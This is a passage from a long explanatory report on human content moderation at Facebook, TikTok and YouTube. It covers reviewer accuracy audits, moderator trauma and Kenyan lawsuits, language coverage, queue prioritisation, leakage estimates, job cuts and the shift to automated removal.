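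For each post, Miguel decides whether it breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counts as an error. He spends less than 30 seconds on each item and reviews up to 400 a day. He has no formal quota, but managers ask him why when his daily total falls into the 200s. He can ask a colleague who knows the rules better, but that takes time.

The rules keep changing. Official updates came every other Wednesday and smaller instructions almost daily. In January 2019, Facebook told reviewers to allow statements of hatred for a whole gender, such as "I hate all men", if the writer mentioned a recent break-up. Without that mention, they still broke the rules. Facebook sent many of these instructions through Workplace, its internal network, which ranked posts by engagement. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the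 top of their feed.

Reviewers in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which describes research by Tania Chatterjee. That leaves about 19 seconds per item if they take no breaks. Reviewers often choose the items that take the least time, which can leave harmful material up and lead to the removal of inoffensive posts.

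### What the accuracy score measures

Each week, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions made by Miguel, a Cognizant reviewer. A second Cognizant employee judged the same posts, and Facebook staff checked some of those judgements. Miguel's "accuracy" was the share of posts on which the auditors agreed with him, and his job was at risk if it fell below 95%. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site in Tampa, Florida, had a target of 98% and scored 92%.

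"Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel said. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct. A reviewer who was right when the auditor was wrong lost a point, unless he won an appeal.

Chance also strongly affects a score based on so few posts. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the auditors 95% of the time in the long run. In a weekly sample of 50, this reviewer will have three or more disagreements, and so score 94% or lower, in about 46% of weeks. With a 98% target, two disagreements are enough to fail, so the same reviewer would fail in about 72% of weeks.

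A very high target also discourages judgement in hard cases. Suppose everyone agrees on 90% of posts, and auditors split 70 to 30 on each of the other 10%. A reviewer who always guesses the majority view scores 90 + 7 = 97%. No other strategy does better, so nobody can reach 98% in the long run. A reviewer who thinks each hard case through, and agrees with the majority on half of them, scores 95%, even if their judgement is better than the auditors'. Reviewers are therefore safest predicting what the auditor will say.

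Agreement is still worth measuring, because users can reasonably expect the same decision from any reviewer. But measuring it cannot reveal mistakes that reviewers and auditors share.

In Phoenix, an auditor Newton calls Randy said reviewers had waited for him in the car park five or six times in a year to threaten him over his rulings. He began bringing a gun to work. Reviewers were among the first to see where a rule failed, and Facebook could change the rules, but Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from sending it questions, apparently because they didn't want to annoy the client. When the rules did not cover images of erotic choking, a team leader invented a test based on whether the fingers pressed into the skin.

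### Trauma and its effect on decisions

Phoenix reviewers had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from disturbing material. Several described symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, which people can develop by witnessing other people's trauma. Some came to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed. Randy told Newton he now thought that multiple gunmen had carried out the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, which the FBI attributes to one.

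A Facebook spokeswoman said these stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience, and a policy manager at the site said most of the posts were mild. Interviews with a dozen people can show that such harm occurred, but not how common it was. A broader, peer-reviewed survey of content moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues found that moderators who more frequently saw distressing material reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, though this link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. The survey measured moderators' health but not the accuracy of their decisions, and the evidence that trauma causes wrong decisions comes mostly from what reviewers say about themselves and their colleagues.

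In 2018 a former contract reviewer in California sued Facebook, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Two years later Facebook paid $52 million to settle the case and provide treatment for American reviewers, according to the NZ Herald. The settlement covered about 11,000 people, with at least $1,000 for each and more for those with a diagnosis. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to mute videos and show them in black and white by default, and to make its contractors offer regular sessions with licensed counsellors.

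Kenyan courts are considering whether Meta is responsible for reviewers it never formally employed. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) traces the litigation to May 2022, when Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting at the Nairobi site where he had worked. Meta decided to close that operation in January 2023, and 183 reviewers then filed a second suit, alleging unfair dismissal and saying that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ them. A judge nevertheless called Meta the "true employer", partly because the reviewers worked in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

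That December, the reviewers' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe PTSD (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). At least 40 reviewers were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines (The Standard, *The human cost of keeping social media clean*).

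The people Kanyanya assessed were suing Meta and had volunteered, so the rate of severe PTSD among all reviewers may be much lower. But even if none of the other 41 claimants had it, the rate among claimants would still be 63%. Without a comparison group, the reports cannot separate the effects of the work from those of earlier experiences or of losing the job. Meta declined to comment on the reports but said reviewers could choose to blur graphic material or view it in black and white.

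In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to be cross-examined on her written evidence (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The reviewers dispute her statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. Another 30 former reviewers have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

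Reviewers have begun to organise across borders. In April 2025, workers from nine countries met in Nairobi to launch a global union alliance (UNI Global Union, *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions*, 2025). The same month, Telus began laying off about 2,000 reviewers in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract there, and TikTok has cut reviewing jobs too. In Turkey, 15 people sued Telus, saying it had dismissed them for organising a union and attending protests. Telus cited a labour ministry report that the dismissals were based on performance (TimesLIVE, *Big tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma*, 2025). When many staff miss their targets, a company can find a performance reason to dismiss almost anyone, which makes retaliation hard to prove or rule out.

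### What 33 moderation professionals said

The people who design and manage this system also see its faults. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six online workshops held in June and July 2022 with 33 professionals, including current and former staff of Meta, Twitter and Google, as well as academics and members of nonprofit groups. Participants listed obstacles to good moderation and chose the most important. In pairs, they mapped how moderation works now, then redrew their maps as if money and technology were no constraint. They then planned what could change within one, five and ten years. Blackwell analysed the transcripts for recurring themes.

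They agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. This means a platform has to state its values instead of claiming neutrality, apply its rules evenly, consider the circumstances of a post, prevent harm as well as react to it, explain its decisions and let users challenge them. Speed targets conflict most directly with considering context, because finding out what a remark means takes time. Jan Smole, who had worked on moderation at TikTok and Facebook, said reviewers under pressure to be productive "game the system" and cut corners, which causes mistakes. Chatterjee's research in India describes the same behaviour.

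Participants blamed business incentives for much of this. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said performance reviews at Facebook rewarded eye-catching new features over slow, essential work such as dealing with the outsourcing sites. She also said that anything Facebook introduced to reduce harm reduced engagement, though users' activity did not change when Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero. A data scientist said that wrong removals bring complaints at once, while the harm from doing too little builds slowly and is hard to measure, so companies drift towards doing less.

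Some researchers doubted that more money would solve the problem. Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, said it would not settle conflicts over values. Matthew Katsaros, a former Facebook researcher, pointed out that the company had already spent billions without clearly improving. Another academic said that in one of the biggest datasets, about a third of labellers disagreed even about posts rated "toxic". No reviewer could reach 98% agreement on posts like those.

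Blackwell has worked for Meta and Twitter and recruited participants mainly through people she knew. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated, and outsourced reviewers were largely absent. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies set priorities than of conditions at the review sites.

### Burmese speakers at Facebook before 2018

In Myanmar, Facebook mainly lacked reviewers who could read the posts. Only about 1% of the population used the internet in 2012, but mobile phone access then became much cheaper, and by 2018 the country had about 18 million Facebook users. Reuters reported in August 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. By June 2018, Accenture had about 60 people in Kuala Lumpur reviewing posts from Myanmar, or about one for every 300,000 users.

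By then the worst violence had already happened. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". The mission did not measure how much the posts had contributed to the violence, but it called for an independent examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide hate speech figures for individual countries.

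Facebook commissioned its own study from Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit consultancy, which concluded in November 2018 that the company had not done enough before that year to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence offline. Facebook agreed, and increased the number of native speakers reviewing posts to about 100 by the end of the year. That was still only one reviewer for every 180,000 users, although nobody has established how many would be enough.

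### Ethiopia as a test of the lessons

Facebook applied part of the lesson in Africa. It announced its first review centre in sub-Saharan Africa in February 2019, according to *Kenya*, a case timeline by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Facebook therefore already had reviewers in Nairobi when war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020.

Facebook had also been warned. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Gathimba (2026) recounts that David Kaye, the UN's expert on free expression, urged social media companies nearly a year before the war to stay in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society and set up channels for urgent reports. She argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect the MSI metric. Ethiopian groups that reported posts through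 Meta's trusted partner programme complained of complacency, and one said Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

In autumn 2021, viral Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to Tigray's ruling party. Some commenters urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported posts but did not hear until eight days after the killing that Facebook would remove one of them. Facebook said that month that it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, but language coverage alone did not ensure that someone reviewed an urgent report in time.

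Abrham Meareg is suing Meta in Kenya. His fellow claimants are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom Facebook users falsely accused of working for the same party, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They want a $1.6 billion fund for victims and enough reviewers with the right language skills and cultural knowledge, according to Nothias. The High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. It scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether the claimants could add new evidence. No court has yet ruled on whether Facebook's ranking or its slow moderation contributed to the killing.

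Reviewers hired for their knowledge of a conflict can also come across material showing violence against people they know. Hellerstein (2023) describes a former university science teacher, whom she calls Wabe, who saw his friends' faces in the material within weeks of joining Sama (*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

### Reviewers by language under European law

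The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language. In autumn 2023 X reported 2,294 for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one each for Polish, Dutch, Croatian and Latvian. The following May, the European Commission said X had since cut its moderation staff by almost 20% and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven.

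A reviewer who works six hours a day, five days a week, covers 30 of the week's 168 hours. Covering a language around the clock therefore takes six people, even if there are few posts to review. If a platform had only one Polish reviewer, an urgent post in Polish would usually have to wait, go to someone using a translation, or be left to software. Platforms increasingly rely on software for languages that few of their reviewers speak.

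The figures are an imperfect guide to review capacity because English-language reviewers serve users around the world, and staff can judge many images without knowing the language of the post. The headcounts also leave out the number of posts, the hours worked and the quality of the decisions. Most importantly, the requirement covers only official EU languages, so platforms don't have to report how many people can review posts in Ethiopian languages such as Amharic or Tigrinya.

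### What contracting out brings, and which terms help

Contracting out helps platforms cover more languages. In a 2018 post that Newton cites, Facebook said contractors let it "scale globally", with reviewers working around the clock at more than 20 sites in over 50 languages. A platform can also add staff quickly after a crisis, as Facebook did for Myanmar. But it can withdraw just as quickly and lose the reviewers' local knowledge. Concentrating the work in a few places is also risky. One participant told Blackwell that a hurricane had cut power across the Philippines and no reviewers there could work.

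Using contractors is also much cheaper than employing reviewers directly. Reviewers in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000. The saving is smaller than that gap, because Facebook would not pay reviewers like engineers if it employed them directly. Still, Facebook could have afforded to pay them more. An extra $10,000 a year for each of its 15,000 reviewers would have cost $150 million, about 2% of its profit in the last quarter of 2018 alone.

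Few contract terms have been tested for their effect on reviewers' health or accuracy. The best evidence supports interactive blurring, which hides an image until the reviewer uncovers the parts needed for a decision. In an experiment, it reduced the emotional impact of the work without making reviewers slower or less accurate. Blurring helps less when reviewers have to study every detail, and its effect may differ over a year on the job, which is much longer than an experiment.

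The union alliance wants stricter terms, which UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* sets out in eight protocols. These include time limits on exposure to harmful material and an end to unrealistic quotas. In its survey, 81% of moderators said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. Limiting exposure is consistent with Spence and colleagues' findings, and looser quotas would remove one reason for reviewers to choose the quickest items. But no published trial has compared reviewers under the protocols with reviewers under ordinary contracts, so the protocols' effect on decisions is unknown.

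## TikTok's review queues and the order in which complaints are handled

Even careful reviewers with enough time do little good if they see the urgent cases last. A team that can handle 100 complaints a day might receive 120, of which 40 are labelled top priority. If it always handles those 40 first, it has time for 60 of the other 80 each day. After 30 days, 600 lower-priority complaints are waiting, and a new one will wait ten days, while a top-priority complaint still gets an answer the same day. If the team had worked in order of arrival, every new complaint would wait six days.

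If every decision this team makes is correct, an audit that rechecks a sample of finished decisions, as Facebook did with its contractors, would find no fault. But people whose complaints have the lower-priority label would still bear all the effects of the staff shortage, so it matters a great deal who assigns the labels and why.

### The labels on one team's dashboard

In 2025 a member of TikTok's safety staff, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed its reporters his team's complaints dashboard. According to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline carried, a complaint that someone had mocked a political figure by comparing them to a chicken ranked above two complaints from teenagers. A 17-year-old in France had reported cyberbullying and impersonation, and a 16-year-old in Iraq had reported that sexualised images purporting to show her were circulating on the app. Some serious cases involving children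 carried the label "P2", meaning lower priority. Some posts encouraging people to join terrorist groups also lacked the top label.

Nick said his team had asked to put cases involving young people ahead of political ones, but was told to keep to the ranking it had been given. He believed TikTok wanted a "strong relationship" with politicians who could regulate or ban it. Meta had a similar reason for putting politicians on its cross-check lists. The dashboard supports Nick's account of the ranking, but the motive is his interpretation.

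TikTok called the claims "fabricated". It said that a specialist queue for other complaints does not delay child-safety cases, because dedicated teams handle those cases "within parallel review structures".

That could be true even if everything the BBC saw was genuine, because the dashboard belonged to one team and the report describes only a few of its cases. The P2 label on Nick's screen did the Iraqi girl no harm if another team had already removed the images of her, but a separate child-safety team didn't help her if her complaint went only to Nick's team. The BBC does not say which happened or how long either teenager waited. TikTok could answer the question by publishing the time from complaint to decision for each type of case.

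Nick also said there were too many cases to keep up with. The order of a queue matters mainly when the team can't clear it every day.

TikTok's safety department has more formal independence than Civic Integrity had at Facebook. TikTok (2026) told British MPs in a letter that the department alone decides how to enforce the rules and that its head reports to the chief executive. If so, the department itself probably set the ranking Nick objected to. He said managers were unreceptive because they did not have to look at such material every day. On his account, the managers who could reorder the queue lacked the knowledge that reviewers gained from reading the complaints.

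### Review by number of views

Most videos never draw a complaint, so TikTok also needs a way to decide which of them people should check. Ali Law, a policy director at the company, described its process to MPs in March 2026 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Software scans every video at upload. Videos that reach certain view counts go through moderation again, and software refers them to a person "where appropriate".

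Checking popular videos first is a sensible way to reduce the total number of harmful views, but it works poorly when a video harms one person. A video with sexualised images of a teenager can do serious damage after 200 views if the viewers are her classmates, yet it may never reach the view threshold for review. Her main protection is then her complaint, and how soon it is reviewed depends on its place in the complaints queue.

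A video can also harm viewers before it reaches the thresholds. Internal documents cite self-harm videos that gained more than 75,000 views before TikTok identified and removed them, according to *States probed TikTok for years*, an article by Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) for the American broadcaster NPR.

### The engine and the brakes

The people who built TikTok's recommendation system relied on reviewers to make it safe. Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer there from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that he and his colleagues paid little attention to what posts contained. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said. He compared his team to the people who build a car's engine and expect the team working on the brakes to do a good job.

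Dividing the work this way is normal, and engineers can't realistically watch every video. But Ding said TikTok tried to improve the algorithm almost weekly to gain market share. Each change can alter which videos spread, so the safety team's past experience becomes a less reliable guide to what to check next. Ding began to notice more borderline posts, which appeared only after users had been browsing for a while. Such posts can stay in the feed even if the safety team removes every violation.

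Ding was reporting an impression, but TikTok staff had seen something similar when they tested the app. One employee followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain, and wrote that it took 20 minutes to fall into a "negative" filter bubble, a feed mostly of such material. The company noted that it could have people label more videos, but that this "requires large human efforts".

### Leakage past the reviewers

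These documents became public by accident. In October 2024, 14 US attorneys general sued TikTok, alleging that it had designed its app to addict young people and had misled the public about the risks. Kentucky's office blacked out the confidential passages in its complaint, but Kentucky Public Radio could still read them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but journalists had already read it.

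The complaint cites TikTok's estimates of "leakage", the share of rule-breaking material that its moderation failed to remove. The percentages below are from Allyn and colleagues, and the last column gives the smallest sample that would produce each percentage.

| TikTok's category | Leakage | Smallest possible sample |
|---|---|---|
| Leading minors off the platform | 30.36% | 17 missed of 56 |
| Minor sexual solicitation | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |
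| Normalisation of paedophilia | 35.71% | 5 of 14 |
| Minor physical abuse | 39.13% | 9 of 23 |
| Glorification of minor sexual assault | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Fetishising minors | 100% | 1 of 1 |

These percentages suggest that staff checked few videos in each category, although larger samples could give the same figures. If TikTok missed 9 of 23 violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 59%. The estimates are therefore decent evidence that TikTok missed a good deal of material harmful to children, but they are too imprecise to show exactly how much. They also don't show how common such material was, because each is a share of the violations, not of all videos.

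Some of the failures came from the instructions reviewers were given, so more accurate reviewers would not have prevented them. One document told reviewers not to act on reports that a user was under 13 unless the account itself listed an age under 13. A reviewer who followed this rule would leave most of the reported children on the app. The complaint also accuses TikTok of letting some popular "high value" creators break its rules, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

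TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". The public has mostly seen passages and summaries chosen by the states' lawyers, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that the filings do not give a date for every document. Some of the dated documents are from as recently as May 2022, but leakage may well have changed since then.

### A screen-time limit that had to leave screen time alone

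The same complaint describes how TikTok judged a tool that was supposed to curb use of the app. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, who could easily bypass it or switch it off. TikTok's three measures of success for the tool did not include less time on the app, and the first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

In an experiment, the prompts cut teenagers' average use by about 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Kentucky says TikTok did not try to strengthen the tool afterwards. TikTok had planned to "revisit the design" only if use fell by more than 10%, which would still have left teenagers on the app for about 98 minutes a day. Reaching an average of 60 minutes would have required a fall of 45%. According to the complaint, the executive Zhu Wenjia approved the tool on condition that it had minimal effect on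 TikTok's "core metrics".

The 10% trigger worked like Meta's guardrails on ranking changes, except that it protected the quantity the time limit was meant to reduce. TikTok says it stands by its safety features, including the limit. A weak default may still help the few teenagers who want a reminder, but TikTok's own test did not justify presenting the limit as a remedy for excessive use.

### Job cuts from Kuala Lumpur to Nashville

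Meanwhile, TikTok was reducing the number of staff who check videos and complaints. It said it cut 500 jobs in Malaysia in 2024, amid speculation that software would take over the work (The Irish Times, 2025). In February 2025 it began cutting its safety teams worldwide. In Berlin it planned to cut 150 safety staff and 15 people working on livestreams, out of a workforce of 400, and give their tasks to AI or outside contractors, according to the EU agency Eurofound (*TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany*, 2025). That August it put more than 400 jobs at risk in London.

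TikTok continued to cut jobs in 2026. In July it announced a net loss of about 300 jobs in Dublin, most of them in safety (Eurofound, *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland*, 2026). It planned to create 320 new posts there (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). It also cut safety staff in Singapore that month. In August it said it would close its Nashville office, cutting 250 jobs, including those of moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

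Announced totals can overstate job losses. In 2025 TikTok said it would cut 300 jobs in Ireland, but by September only about 30 people were due to lose their jobs, and the company was hiring for 70 other positions (Eurofound, 2025).

Sky News understood that agency workers in other countries, rather than software, would replace some of the London staff, according to a version of its story on Radio Royal. For those jobs, TikTok was choosing cheaper or more flexible reviewers over its own employees.

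Law told MPs that some of the people who left had been labelling videos to train AI, work that technical progress had made unnecessary, and others had trained colleagues in the rules. He said the remaining staff could specialise in difficult cases. He also said automation had cut the amount of graphic violent or sexual material passed to reviewers by 76%, a real benefit because reviewing such material can harm people. When TikTok made its 2026 cuts, it told The Straits Times that it was centralising staff in "key operating hubs" (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). It did not attribute those cuts to AI, though it did cite AI and automation in Dublin.

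### Unions, MPs and regulators

TikTok staff in Berlin went on strike in July and September 2025. The Trades Union Congress and online safety campaigners in Britain asked MPs to investigate the London cuts (*Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*). The Irish union representing TikTok workers argued in an open letter that only good-quality jobs could provide the fast response and oversight that users need, and called for stronger regulation (Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*). Unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but those members also know what the software misses.

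The Independent reported that the Commons committee said the plan "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators. Law replied in November 2025 that the evidence showed AI, contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that TikTok had "come up empty" because it shared neither the data nor a risk assessment (Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025)).

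At the hearing in March 2026, Law said TikTok had tested the changes before making them and had given some of the results to Ofcom, the British regulator. MPs also asked why he had called the cuts "proposals" when Sky News reported that redundancies had already taken place. Law said that some staff had signed settlements but that the consultation was still open.

That day, a police report said sex offenders had been using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing on livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, an MP on the committee, said a person would have spotted this instantly. TikTok had known of the danger since at least 2022, when an internal investigation found that viewers had sent a million gifts in one month to children engaged in "transactional" behaviour. TikTok says users under 18 cannot receive gifts, and Law said the company checks the age of anyone who starts a livestream.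 More reviewers might have caught some of these streams, though the problem predates the recent cuts.

Ofcom increased its supervision of TikTok in May 2026 after the company refused to make significant changes to children's feeds (Figueiredo, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff*). That dispute is about ranking, so it doesn't settle whether TikTok's remaining reviewers are enough.

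### Why 97% automatic removal says nothing about what was missed

TikTok's main public evidence for its shift from human moderators to AI is its removal figures. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

Suppose users post 1,000 forbidden videos on each of two platforms. On the first, software removes 970 and reviewers remove the other 30. On the second, software removes 97, reviewers remove three, and 900 stay up. Both platforms can truthfully report that 97% of their removals were automatic. If the second platform then lays off its reviewers, its automatic share rises to 100%, but 903 forbidden videos stay up instead of 900.

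TikTok's other figures also leave out the rule-breaking videos it failed to remove. It says it removes more than 99% of rule-breaking videos "proactively", before any user reports them, but this is a percentage of the videos it removed, so a platform that rejected every user complaint would score 100%. TikTok told MPs that 93% of the misinformation videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025 had no views, up from 80.1% a year earlier. That is good evidence that it now acts faster on the misinformation it catches, but the figure excludes the videos it missed, however many people watched them.

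Law also told MPs that violating videos make up 0.7% of content on the platform. TikTok calculates this percentage from the videos it has removed, so it leaves out violating videos that TikTok missed. The figure had fallen to 0.5% by the end of 2025, which could mean that users broke the rules less often or that TikTok caught fewer violations.

The number of videos TikTok removed without automated detection fell abruptly around the time of the London cuts. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them through automated detection, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the next quarter, it removed 184.0 million, 178.0 million of them through automated detection, according to Khusoko. All other removals therefore fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. Software may have caught videos that reviewers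 used to find, or reviewers may have found fewer of the videos that software missed. TikTok may also have changed how it counts removals.

Wrongful removals are slightly easier to see than violations that stay up. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 5% of the number it removed. The true number of wrongful removals is probably higher, since some users never appeal.

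Kentucky's complaint quotes an internal message in which TikTok called its moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they "do not account for the content that we miss". TikTok's leakage estimates were an attempt to count that content, but Kentucky says the company did not disclose them.

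## Replacing reviewers with software: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025 and 2026

YouTube and Facebook gave reviewers' work to software before TikTok did. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they sent reviewers home and relied more heavily on classifiers. Both published figures from before and after the change, which makes it a rough natural experiment in moderating with fewer people. The comparison is rough because the pandemic also affected what people posted, and both companies changed their software at the same time. The classifiers of 2020 were also much weaker than the language models Meta uses today, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the episode still shows which parts of the work depended on people.

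### YouTube's record quarter

YouTube's software normally flagged videos that might be harmful, and reviewers then judged them. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would leave up more videos that broke the rules, or let software remove videos without review, which would take down more harmless ones.

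YouTube chose to remove too much, saying that protecting its users came first. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

The 2020 figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the 2022 figures come from Google (2022), which owns YouTube.

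| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The share of removals that creators appealed barely changed in 2020, from 2.7% to 2.9%, while the success rate of those appeals doubled. This is good evidence that removals became less accurate, but it doesn't give the true error rate. That rate was probably well below the 50% success rate of appeals, because people who appeal are more likely to be in the right than people who don't. It was almost certainly higher than 1.4%, the share of all removals reversed on appeal, because most creators never appealed. They also had less reason to appeal,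 since YouTube usually gave no strike for a video that no reviewer had seen.

In September 2020 YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). He said trained reviewers mattered most for nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. By late 2022 appeals succeeded less often than before the pandemic, but the drop can't be attributed to the reviewers alone because the software had also had two years to improve.

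### What Facebook could not review from home

At Facebook, the effect depended on which rule was being enforced. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of Instagram posts it acted on for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.3 million to 275,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The number for child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about 1 million to 479,000. On Facebook itself, it acted on fewer posts for suicide and self-injury (911,000, down from 1.7 million) but more for child nudity and exploitation (9.5 million, up from 8.6 million).

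Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed the falls to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied on people to judge this material and to improve the software that looked for it, and it did not want them viewing such graphic posts at home near their families. Over the same months, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million because it had expanded automation in several languages.

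Appeals almost disappeared because Facebook often could not offer them. Users could still register disagreement, and staff studied these complaints in bulk to find faults in the system. Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules, although it received no appeals in that category. Correcting errors in bulk has an advantage over ordinary appeals because staff can fix a fault that affects thousands of posts, but it does little for a user who lost a post to a one-off mistake.

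Facebook also stopped measuring the prevalence of nudity and of violent and graphic material that quarter, because it put its remaining capacity into removing posts. As a result, when it relied on its software most, it knew less than usual about what that software missed.

Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that by the third quarter, the number of Instagram posts Facebook acted on had recovered to 1.3 million for suicide and self-injury and 1.0 million for child nudity and exploitation. Facebook still had reduced review capacity but was giving its reviewers the most sensitive material first. The recovery suggests that a smaller staff can do much of the essential work if the company chooses carefully what to show them.

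### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes in 2025

In January 2025 Meta did the opposite of what YouTube had done in 2020. It stopped using software to search for many less serious violations and relied on users to report them, but it kept searching for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. It announced the change along with the end of its American fact-checking programme.

Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved mistakes in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It did this by turning off automated systems that made too many errors, raising the thresholds of others, and sometimes requiring more than one review before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)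 reported a reduction of more than 75% by the next quarter.

A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if it gets no better at judging them. Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful content in early 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and its spam removals halved, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

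Accuracy may have improved too. In the third quarter, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). But if the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 10%, that alone would reduce mistakes by only a third. Unless accuracy improved much more in the United States than elsewhere, most of the 75% reduction in mistakes there came from removing less content.

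Removing fewer posts can leave more harmful ones up. Meta said their prevalence was largely unchanged, except that on Facebook bullying rose slightly and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objected that Meta had also changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech. If a company narrows its definition of hate speech, measured prevalence can stay level while users see more posts that the old rules would have forbidden.

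### Software in the launch review

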